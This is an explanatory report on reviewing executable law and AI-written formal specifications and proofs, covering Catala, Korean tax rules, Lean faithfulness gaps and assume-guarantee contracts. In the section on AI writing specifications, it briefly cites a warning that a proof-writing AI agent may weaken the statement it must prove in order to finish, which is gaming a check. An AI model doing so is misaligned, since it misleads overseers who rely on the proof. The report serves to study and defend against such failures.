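|---|---|---|---|
| Single person | the general rule | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Qualifying couple | both, and the exception has priority | $500,000 | $0 |
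| Qualifying couple, but the programmer forgot the word "exception" | both, and neither has priority | none | none, because the program stops with an error |

The conflict in the last row comes from a programming mistake, but the law itself can also cause one. Suppose Congress added a limit of $300,000 for homes in flood zones and did not specify whether it also applied to couples. For a qualifying couple in a flood zone, two exceptions would apply with different limits, and the program would stop. Stopping is better than silently choosing a limit, because the choice is a legal question.

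However, Catala reports a conflict only when somebody runs a case in which both exceptions apply. The consistency checks for aircraft requirements try every combination of conditions, so they don't depend on anyone thinking of the right case.

A missing rule is harder to notice than a conflict. In Catala, as in law, a yes-or-no condition is false unless some rule makes it true. If a programmer forgets the rule that makes foster parents eligible for a benefit, the program will refuse them without reporting an error.

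### How a programmer and a lawyer work together

Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer write the code with a lawyer present. Together they first list the facts the law depends on, including those it only implies, and then go through the text paragraph by paragraph. They can run test cases as they go, and Catala shows which passage of the law produced each result.

Even the first sentence of section 121 raises questions that a quick reader could miss. One is how long "2 years" is. Catala has no built-in year, so somebody has to look up the length, which a regulation sets at 730 days. Another is whether the seller must have owned the home and lived in it at the same time. The law doesn't require this, so somebody who rented a flat for two years, then bought it and moved out, could sell it two years later and qualify.

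This is slow work. In four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers, Merigoux and colleagues covered about 15% of section 121 and produced about 350 lines, including the text of the law, or about 44 lines an hour. They chose the section because a lawyer considered it one of the hardest in the tax code, so easier laws should go faster.

A lawyer who helped write the code may share the programmer's misunderstandings, so another lawyer should review it. There is little evidence on how well that would work. Merigoux and colleagues planted an error in part of the section 121 code, replacing ≤ with ≥, and showed it to 18 French law students with no programming experience. The students had ten minutes to read the code and 15 minutes to ask questions. Afterwards, seven were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

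Merigoux and colleagues found this result very encouraging because the students had received only a two-hour introduction. The students also didn't know US tax law, and the result does show that some beginners can follow the code. But five of the seven certified code that contained an error. This looks like the bias towards approval that Kaufman and colleagues found among Python programmers, and it is a reason not to rely on a lawyer's signature alone.

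### French benefits and income tax

The same team formalized the whole calculation of French family benefits. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The Catala version has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

The team compared its results with those of the official online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers also read its source code, which is part of an open-source project called OpenFisca. They found that the code left out a rule that exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income limit. The comparison had presumably missed this error because none of the test cases was a well-off family of this kind. OpenFisca's developers corrected it.

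Researchers have also translated the rules for French housing benefits into Catala. Bae (2026) reports in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that they found many small choices of interpretation through legal analysis and interviews. Comparing the outputs of two programs could not have revealed a choice that both made in the same way.

France's income tax program is far larger. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reports that it has 92,000 lines of M, a language the tax authority designed around 1990, and 35,000 lines of C. The authority had published most of the M code but withheld the C code for security reasons. The researchers wanted to build a replacement, Mlang, that the public could inspect and run.

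First they had to find out exactly what M programs mean, which took over a year. One difficulty was how M treats a box that the taxpayer leaves blank. Here is a simplified example with invented names:

```
tax_break = if (children + 0 > 2) then larger_break else basic_break
```

The "+ 0" turns a blank into zero, though it looks pointless. Without it, a taxpayer who left the box for children blank would get an undefined tax break instead of the basic one. A tax lawyer could know the law perfectly and still miss this.

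Mlang passed all 476 usable tests from the set that the authority's lawyers had written by hand. This is good evidence that Mlang matches the official program, but weaker evidence that either follows the law. If the official program misapplies a rule that no lawyer tested, Mlang probably repeats the mistake.

### When two people encode the same law

A reviewer's approval of a translation shows only that one person found that reading of the law acceptable. When two people translate the law into code independently and get different results, they may have found a passage with more than one reasonable meaning. Running both versions on real cases then shows how many people the difference affects.

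Bae describes an experiment by Witt and colleagues in which people with legal training separately encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions differed unless they had first agreed on the key terms. They also struggled with ambiguous sentences and passages that depended on other parts of the act or other laws. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) concludes that people who labelled the same provisions differently had found several valid interpretations.

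Agreeing on terms beforehand makes the versions easier to compare, but it can hide the differences that reviewers should find. It would be better for each coder to define the terms alone first, so the team has a record of where they differed.

*ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about a similar experiment, argues that similar encodings aren't necessarily correct. It suggests telling coders how the rules should behave, but not how to write the code, and then testing whether their code behaves that way. This is a good test of coding skill, but it doesn't test whether the expected behaviour reflects the right reading of the law, so a team also needs independent readings.

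Bae's own study shows how much one sentence can matter. South Korea gives tax and other advantages to small and medium enterprises, and it tightened the definition in 2015. A transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A second sentence excluded these firms from the usual three-year grace period for firms that outgrow the limits. It has two possible readings:

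- The exclusion lasts only as long as the transitional protection, so the three-year grace period begins when that protection ends.
- The exclusion is permanent, so a firm that is still too large loses its status in April 2018.

Bae encoded both readings and compared the results with 10,901 annual reports in which listed firms had stated their status. The readings gave different answers for 189 reports from 78 firms. The firms' statements matched permanent exclusion in 130 of these and the other reading in 59. A practising lawyer also preferred permanent exclusion but recommended presenting both. A reviewer who had thought only of permanent exclusion could have approved the code without realising that the rule could be read another way.

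The firms' statements can't settle what the law means, because firms can misread it too. Some statements were also extracted incorrectly, and before Bae corrected those records, the two readings fitted them about equally well.

Bae had a second person independently classify 385 of the statements to measure how reliable these labels were. The two agreed on 91%. Most of the disagreements were over 28 statements that said only "not applicable", which the second person treated as "no" and Bae left undecided. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 352 of 353. Classifying a statement is much easier than encoding a statute, but the result shows that most disagreement can come from a single phrase, which a team can then discuss.

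If two versions are executable, reviewers can find differences by running them instead of reading them. Bae mentions work by Vernie and Grabmair in which a program searches for cases where different translations of EU rules give different answers. A lawyer can then judge a specific case instead of comparing two pieces of code. But as with two reviewers' lists of errors, the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

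### Reviewing a law that keeps changing

The French tax authority updates its program every year. Catala makes part of this easier because reviewers can go straight from an amended paragraph of the law to the code below it. But an amendment can also affect code elsewhere.

In the nationality program, changing one condition could mean revising many rules. Its early rules included the condition "x is a parent of y". But under a later section, an illegitimate child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so a man can become the child's legal father years after the birth. Sadri and her colleagues had to change the condition to "x is a parent of y on date z" and revise every rule that mentioned a parent. Sergot and colleagues report that once the program had hundreds of rules, luck largely determined whether a change was easy or required major restructuring.

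Section 121 has a similar dependency. A widow or widower can use the $500,000 limit for up to two years after their spouse's death if the couple met the conditions for married couples just before it. If Congress changed those conditions, the result for widows and widowers would change too, even if the paragraph about them didn't. Reviewers therefore need to check everything that depends on an amended paragraph, as with the bank's definitions.

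Even that may not be enough, because some of the most important changes are outside the main text. Korea's transitional provision, for example, is in a supplement to the amendment, so a reviewer who compared only the old and new main texts would have missed it. For the reports from 2015 to 2017, including it raised the agreement between Bae's program and the firms' statements from 83–86% to 89–90%. The same reviewer would have seen the change in the revenue limits, but applying the 2025 limits to all the earlier years changed only 3.5% of the decisions about size and had almost no effect on agreement.

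Using the newest version of every document doesn't work either. The US publishes many tax amounts for the next year in the autumn, so in November the newest document is the wrong one for the current tax year. In Bae's tests on 2,000 artificial US tax returns, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them. Programs also have to keep old versions of the law, because people still need decisions about earlier years. Bae's collection includes 39 versions of the Korean act and 45 of the decree that implements it.

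None of these projects measured whether reviewers find more errors by reading only the changes or by rereading everything. Rereading everything is practical for a small program. At 100 lines an hour, each reader would need about 15 hours for the family benefits code, and may find old mistakes as well as new ones. The M code for income tax would take 920 hours, or 230 working days at four hours a day, so a yearly review has to concentrate on the changes and whatever depends on them.

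For a program of that size, the team should also run the old and new versions on the same set of households and list everyone whose result changed. A lawyer can then check whether the amendment should have affected those people and whether anyone is missing from the list. The test cases need updating too; for example, many of the French tests were written for earlier editions of the tax code and described situations that the current program would reject.

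### Language models that translate law

Language models can now do much of the translation, though published error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as correct. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested several models on 89 French provisions that people had already translated into Catala. Given 16 examples, GPT-4.1 wrote code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time. The best models with extra training on Catala reached 93.3%.

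Catala can parse code with valid syntax, but that code may still give the wrong answer. Lorenzo and colleagues also measured how closely the code resembled the human version, but didn't run it on test cases. In one of the outputs they examined by hand, the model left out an exception that the law introduces with "except in the case of" and added a date condition that wasn't in the text. They don't claim that the code is usable without corrections.

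Dates were a common problem. For one housing benefit amount of €8,181, the human version applied from January to September 2023, but a model's version ran until the end of December. In other cases, the article didn't contain the date, so the model made one up. Putting the law beside the code doesn't help a reviewer catch a mistake like this, because the correct date is outside the article.

Language models have also made errors with changes to the law. Bae cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which models applied single amendments to German statutes exactly right only half the time. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models were strongly biased towards the newer law when choosing which version applied to Chinese court cases.

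In November 2026, Bae had newer models write programs for the Korean rules. These are the average results for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Law given to the model | Agreement with Bae's reading | Agreement with firms' statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Main provisions for the right date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |

The best programs disagreed with Bae's reading about 1% of the time. They disagreed with the firms' statements 11% of the time, about as often as Bae's own program did. Most of that 11% probably doesn't come from misreading the law. When Bae examined 60 of the remaining disagreements between his program and the statements, about a third seemed to involve ownership rules that his program left out, and about a quarter involved grace periods that firms had used before the data began. Testing the programs only against Bae's reading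 would not have revealed either problem.

The provisions a model receives can greatly affect the programs it writes. For the 2015 reports of firms covered by the transitional provision, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 matched 93.5% of the statements when the model received the transitional provision, but 34.8% when it received only the main provisions. A reviewer should therefore check which legal texts the model had before checking its code.

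One program gave the protected firms the ordinary three-year grace period because the model did not have the transitional provision. The answers were still correct for reports up to 2017, so tests on those years would have passed. From 2018 on, the program treated firms as small or medium enterprises even though, on Bae's reading, they had lost that status.

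## When AI writes the specification as well as the proof

A lawyer who reviews a model's code can compare it with the statute, but most software starts from a much vaguer request. A language model can now turn that request into a formal specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the specification. If nobody reads the specification, nothing in this process checks that the program does what people wanted.

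In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) agrees with Donaldson that models suit proof writing because a checker rejects invalid proofs. But in *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug. A team can prevent this by approving the statement first and not letting the agent change it, but then someone on the team must be able to judge it.

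### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided part of this problem by starting from tests that already existed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project used fuzz tests, which are small programs that call a library with huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Claude proved roughly this about 239 tests:

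> for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

Unlike a fuzz test, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers every input up to the size limit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

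The statement fits in one sentence and hardly changes from one library to the next, so a reviewer can judge it quickly. Claude also had little chance to choose an easier property, because the specifications were converted automatically from the existing tests. But the statement depends on formal models of a RISC-V processor and Linux. A mistake in either model could affect all 239 proofs, so those models deserve most of a reviewer's time. Anthropic is publishing trusted components that were not yet public and has invited independent checks.

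Somebody who uses one of these libraries could easily overlook the conditions:

- The program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. An application that calls the library from several threads gets no guarantee.
- The proof is about code compiled for RISC-V, so it doesn't automatically cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor.
- Claude fixed bugs in some libraries first. The proof then covers only the corrected version.

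Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test shows how weak the property can be. A decompression library that ignored its input and returned nothing would never crash. It would pass a fuzz test that only calls the decompressor, but fail one that compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original. OpenNET also reports a stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the standard, RFC 1950. A reviewer of that proof has to compare the formal statement with the text of the standard, which takes more work than judging "doesn't crash".

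Broader security properties take far more text to specify. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved that the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol has several security properties, such as protecting past messages if an attacker later steals a key. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. At 100 lines an hour, one reader would need 260 hours to read those 26,000 lines once, or 65 working days at four hours a day.

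### When Lean checks a different theorem

Mathematicians usually have a precise statement before anyone formalizes it, which should make mistakes easier to spot. Fermat's Last Theorem is about as easy as a case can be:

> for n > 2, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem's statement depends, directly or indirectly, on little more than whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who remembers school algebra can check it. Nobody has to review the intermediate theorems, because they are part of the proof.

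Most research theorems involve objects whose definitions depend on many other definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses how far readers can trust these papers. The code is a good sign, since the three papers that OpenAI had retracted, over a sign error, all lacked it. But if an AI wrote the code, readers have to do some tests before trusting a paper, and for many of these papers nobody had yet done them systematically.

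The post, as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. A reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" will probably assume that the code proves the main result, though OpenAI never said that it did.

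Comparing the main theorem in the code with the one in the paper exposes a mismatch like that. Smaller differences are harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) In simplified form, with f continuous on K and ∃ meaning "there is":

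```
A:  K is compact and not empty  →  ∃x in K. ∀y in K. f(y) ≤ f(x)
B:  K is compact                →  ∃x in K. ∀y in K. f(y) ≤ f(x)
C:  K is compact                →  ∀y in K. ∃x in K. f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

Only A is right. B is false because the empty set is compact and has no point where f could reach a maximum. C requires only that for each point y there is some point x where f is at least as high, which is always true because x can be y itself.

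People would soon discover the problem with B because every attempt to prove it would fail. C is more dangerous because its proof takes only one line, like the proof about the function that always returns the empty list, and somebody could cite C as though it were the real theorem.

An impossible condition can also make a statement trivially true. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026), which tested systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. One input was the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ. A system called Kimina translated the step into a Lean theorem in which x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is provable even though the step is wrong. A reviewer can catch this by trying to prove in Lean that at least one x meets the condition.

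Cornish and colleagues found such cases without human judges. They altered valid steps from mathematical arguments to make them wrong, then had the systems formalize them. If Lean can prove the formal version of a wrong step, the translation must have changed its meaning. This method finds only some of the unfaithful translations, so it gives a minimum rate. They tested eight systems, four of them trained specially for formalization, on a benchmark of 12,784 steps. Among those four, the better a system was at formalizing correct arguments, the more often it silently corrected wrong ones.

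*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar problem with a tool that translates real students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that the tool had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. The Lean statement then didn't compile, so the tool revised it until it did, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake.

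The same could happen to someone who asks a model to formalize a contradictory requirement. The model may return a sensible specification of something slightly different, so the person never learns that the original requirement was contradictory. An error rate measured only on correct inputs would not reveal this.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but deeply concerned about calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think doing so would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources. Speed also matters for reviewers, who can reasonably skip standard library definitions because of their long record of use but have to read a definition that a model wrote last week.

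### How often the specifications are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, which is a statement about what the result must be. For these programs, the verifier had checked, for example, that they always finish, but not that they give the right answer.

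The programs included some expected answers, but Dafny assumes these during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the method, which was never meant to prove more than this. Reading 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct would be a mistake. On two harder sets of tasks, about one in ten accepted programs had a postcondition, which is better but still low.

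Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every program to have a postcondition referring to a separately written specification. Of the Rust programs it verified, 11.5% on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, the specifications must have allowed wrong answers. As an illustration, they give a specification for "return the largest number" that requires only that the answer be at least 0. The specification for ladder rungs has the same weakness.

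Their check for a missing reference to the specification takes less than a hundredth of a second. In an early audit of their own system, about 27% of verified components failed it. The check can reject a good specification that states its requirement directly, and it accepts a useless one that has the right name, so a person still has to look at the results. Because it is so fast, a team should run it before human review begins.

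Tolmach and Klaus collect results from other researchers, which appear here with those of Vempaty and colleagues:

| Named in | What the model wrote | How researchers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, November 2026 | Dafny programs, Claude Opus 4.7 | automatic search for a postcondition | 94.7% of verified programs had none |
| Vempaty and colleagues, November 2026 | Rust programs with specifications, Claude Opus 4.7 | hidden tests | 11.5% and 14.8% of verified programs failed |
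| Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026 | graduate-level mathematics in Lean, an AI agent | faithfulness to the original | 89.5% compiled, 60.5% were faithful |
| Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026 | models of real distributed systems, several leading AI models | agreement with the actual code | nearly 100% on syntax, about 46% on agreement |

The last row comes from SysMoBench, which asked Claude for a formal model of how the data store Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The mistake is especially awkward for reviewers, because someone who knows Raft well would recognise everything in the model and might approve it for that reason.

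Specifications can also assume too much. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programs in Lean, includes a task with a list and a number k, where k can be at most the number of distinct elements in the list. A model wrote this assumption with < instead of ≤. A proof based on that specification would not cover the case where the two numbers are equal, so the program could do anything there. A test of that case exposed the error.

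These rates come from short tasks, mostly with models that newer ones have surpassed. Better models will probably write fewer faulty specifications, but reviewers may then get less practice at noticing faults. Even when incorrect assertions were common, the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study accepted half of them.

### Tools that help people judge a specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so tools should learn as much as possible from each question they put to the user. One of his examples is the request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, [1, 3, 4]. For the second meaning, he gives two requirements:

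- every element of the result occurs exactly once in the input
- every element that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

These conditions determine which numbers belong in the result, but they also allow [4, 3, 1, 1], which is in the wrong order and has a new duplicate. Since even a specialist's two-line illustration can have such gaps, a reviewer shouldn't expect to notice them by reading alone.

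There is little evidence that translating a specification back into English helps people who don't read formal notation. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, English comments gave no overall benefit, and comments that left out a condition did harm. The translations may be fairly reliable, though. Of the 40 unfaithful steps that experts found in *LeanSide*, only four involved a mistake in translating Lean back into English, and three of those also had a mistake in the Lean.

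A greater danger is that a model that has seen the original request will describe the intended statement instead of the written one. For the theorem about 3ˣ = 5, it might leave out the words "natural number", the only clue that something is wrong. The team should therefore give the translating model the formula without the request. Even a perfect translation of "the output is in order" doesn't reveal which requirements are missing.

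**Generated examples** can do more to expose omissions. Lahiri describes a method that takes a correct result, changes it, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version. He applies it to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result have no repeats. For the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3], the correct result is [2]. Here are three wrong results one could try:

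| Wrong result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [1] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2] | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result. GPT-4's version lacked this requirement, but expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". In the full evaluation, the method found three such wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors that people had also missed.

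This method is a form of negative testing that changes the answers instead of the code, so a team can use it before the program exists. The evaluation compared the method with earlier human labels and didn't measure whether people review better with it. The method also needs correct answers to start from, and these should not come from the model that wrote the specification, because it may repeat its own misreading.

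**Asking users about ambiguous cases** is the approach best supported by evidence from real users. TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a program, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user about it. For example, if the program should find the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], TiCoder might ask whether [2, 2] is right. Answering "no" rules out every version that keeps repeats. Most of the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study missed almost the same point when it appeared in a general assertion.

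Lahiri reports a controlled study in which 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. The study was small, the tasks were short, and the developers judged programs rather than formal specifications, but the gain is large enough to make the approach worth trying in specification reviews.

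Its weakness is that it prompts the user only when the versions disagree. Suppose each version independently has a 10% chance of being correct, and all the incorrect ones share one misreading of the request. The tool can then reveal the misreading only if at least one version is correct, and with ten versions the chance of that is 65%. If each version has only a 1% chance, this falls to about 10%. The tool is therefore least likely to reveal the most widely shared misreadings. If every version of the bank's transfer program counted uncleared cheques as available money, the user would never be asked about it. A payments expert should add some cases before seeing any that the tool suggests. Generating many versions also becomes expensive for large programs, as Lahiri acknowledges.

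A second model, used as a critic, can read far more than a person can. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. They counted a function as finished only after a second agent had checked the first one's work. By November 2026 the second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, but this total doesn't show how many mistakes it missed. A better safeguard was that each translation had to give the same results as real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it.

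Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models checked specifications that other models had written for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Suppose 40 of 100 specifications are faulty, roughly the rate in the study of graduate-level mathematics. A model that catches 30 of them and never rejects a good one approves 70, of which 10 are faulty. Those 10 are probably the most plausible-looking ones, which human reviewers also tend to approve.

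A critic may make the same mistake as the author even if it is a different AI model, because both were probably trained on many of the same texts. A critic trained on the Raft paper could well have approved Claude's model of Etcd, but comparing that model with Etcd's actual behaviour could have shown where they differ.

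## Dividing a large specification into parts that can be reviewed separately

One person would need 65 working days to read the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs. Ten people could read a tenth each and finish in under seven days, but only if each tenth can be understood without the other nine. Engineers try to make the parts of a system understandable on their own by writing a contract for each one. The contract lists the assumptions made about the part's surroundings and what the part guarantees when those assumptions hold.

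*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a part as meeting its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, so the part may do anything when the assumption is false.

### A pump, a sensor and a controller

Suppose a pump fills a water tank that overflows at 100 cm. A sensor measures the level, and a controller switches the pump on and off. Their contracts might be:

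| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | the level is between 0 and 120 cm | sends a reading every second, within 2 cm of the true level |
| Controller | a reading arrives every second | sends a command within 1 second of each reading, which is "off" if the reading is 90 cm or more, and otherwise "on" or "off" |
| Pump | every command is "on" or "off" | stops within 3 seconds of "off", stays off until the next "on", and never raises the level by more than 1 cm a second |

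Someone then has to prove two things. Each part's assumption must follow from the other parts' guarantees, and the guarantees together must imply that the tank never overflows. If the tank starts nearly empty, the worst case is this:

| Moment | Level is below |
|---|---|
| Last reading under 90 cm | 92 cm |
| Next reading, 1 second later | 93 cm |
| "Off" command, up to 1 second later | 94 cm |
| Pump stops, up to 3 seconds later | 97 cm |

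An electronics engineer can now judge whether the sensor is accurate to 2 cm without knowing anything about pumps. If the owner buys a pump that takes 5 seconds to stop, the limit rises to 99 cm, and nobody has to review the sensor or the controller again.

Someone still needs to check for gaps between the contracts. The table omits rain, so the calculation is wrong if the tank has no lid. The pump's engineer could reasonably assume that someone else was responsible for rain, so at least one person should review all the contracts together and ask what else can change the level.

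### When two parts rely on each other

The proof about the tank is circular, because the sensor is accurate only if the level stays within its range, and the level stays within that range only because the sensor is accurate. Circular reasoning is harmless in this proof but not in some others.

Suppose the controller and the pump also have these contracts for starting up:

- The controller eventually sends "start", provided that the pump eventually reports "ready".
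- The pump eventually reports "ready", provided that the controller eventually sends "start".

Each part assumes exactly what the other guarantees, but that doesn't ensure the pump will start. If each part waits for the other, both meet their contracts and the tank stays empty forever. Two reviewers could each correctly approve one part even though the whole system fails.

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) show that parts specified separately can sometimes, but not always, rely on each other's guarantees. Their example is two processes that repeatedly copy each other's value, with both values starting at 0. If each process guarantees that its value is always 0, assuming the other's is too, then both values stay at 0. If each instead guarantees that its value eventually becomes 1, assuming the other's does too, then both processes meet their specifications, but neither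 value ever becomes 1.

"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment. The first process to change its value would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. There is no definite moment at which "Eventually 1" is violated, because a process that has not yet changed its value could still do so later.

Abadi and Lamport prove that circular reasoning is sound under two main conditions:

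1. The assumptions are safety properties.
2. Each part keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds.

This can be proved by contradiction. If a guarantee ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. All the guarantees would have held until then, so all the assumptions would have too. By the second condition, every guarantee would then have to hold through that step as well, which contradicts the failure. For some styles of specification, the proof also needs a rule that two parts never change their outputs in the same step.

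A team can often repair a contract by replacing "eventually" with a deadline. Suppose the pump must report "ready" within 5 seconds, provided that the controller sends "start" within 5 seconds. A pump that waits for "start" would miss its deadline at the same moment as the controller, rather than a step later, which would break the second condition. A reviewer who looked only at the pump could therefore find the fault.

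It is simpler to avoid circular dependencies between parts where possible. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a rule for two parts where only one relies on the other, and reports that the rule has been quite useful for safety properties.

### When division saves work

Ten parts form 45 pairs, and any pair might interact. Suppose a team divides a 5,000-line specification, about the size of seL4's, into ten equal parts. Each reviewer reads one part, its contract, and the contracts of the parts it interacts with. The amount of reading then depends on how many pairs interact and how long the contracts are:

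| Interacting pairs | Lines per contract | Lines each reviewer reads | Lines all ten read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 45 | 20 | 700 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 45 | 200 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

At 100 lines an hour, each reviewer in the first case needs less than 6 hours, compared with 50 for one person reading everything. In the last case, each needs 25 hours, and the team reads five times as much as it would without contracts. Dividing a specification lets people work at the same time on parts they know about and reduces what they must reread after a change, but it never reduces the total number of lines.

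Dividing a specification can also greatly reduce the number of interactions reviewers must consider. A specification with 1,000 definitions has 499,500 pairs of definitions, but if it is divided into ten parts of 100, only 49,500 of those pairs are within a single part. Contracts between the parts spare reviewers the other 450,000 pairs only if the contracts cover every way one part can affect another. In seL4, a reply capability anywhere in memory implies something about a thread elsewhere, and a contract could easily omit a connection like that.

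In *Composition*, Lamport (1998) argues that dividing a proof usually makes it harder. Somebody has to invent the assumptions and check that they fit together, and at best the remaining steps are the same as in an undivided proof. If proofs grow quadratically, as Lamport also expected, and the parts share no data, ten separate proofs might need only a tenth as many lines in total. When the parts do share data, most of that saving disappears, because the proof about one part has to mention the variables of the others.

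Lamport made two exceptions. Division is worthwhile if the parts are small enough for a computer to check automatically, and it is unavoidable if somebody wants to use a part in several systems. The first exception probably covers far more cases now that AI can write long proofs. Tools such as the one in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) search for proofs one part at a time. Reviewers don't read the proofs, so for them the main drawback of division is the extra text in the contracts.

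Reuse saves reviewers work as well. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a library of modules with proved guarantees. One module might ensure that a system records every payment instruction before issuing it, which is useful whatever the budget or purpose of the payment. If people had to describe such behavior again for each application, they could leave out an effect or a condition each time.

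Some systems are much easier to divide than others. The developers of the CompCert compiler could prove each translation step correct independently, whereas the parts of a kernel all work on the same data. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a US military project on secure vehicles, suggests that this is one reason the seL4 kernel took 13 person-years, not counting general tools, while CompCert took only three.

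### Properties that belong to the whole system

Some requirements can't be divided by giving each part a copy. Suppose the tank's owner accepts a 0.2% chance of an overflow each year, and the sensor, controller and pump each have at most a 0.1% chance of failing. Each part meets the 0.2% limit on its own, but the total risk could be 0.3%. Someone has to divide the limit among the parts, for example by allowing each 0.06%.

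Even that isn't enough if failures have a common cause. Suppose the owner adds an emergency valve that also has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the valve and the pump's switch fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If both depend on the same power supply, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. Separate contracts for the valve and the switch could be the same in both cases.

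Secrets can also leak when parts that are harmless on their own are combined. Suppose one part of a system publishes a random digit, 4. Another part adds this digit to a secret digit, 7, and publishes the last digit of the sum, 1. Either published digit alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who sees both can subtract 4 from 1, add 10 and get 7. A reviewer who checks one part at a time would approve both parts.

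Physical systems have a similar problem with stability. Two parts that each settle after a disturbance on their own can amplify each other's movements when connected. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general rule for when connected parts remain stable.

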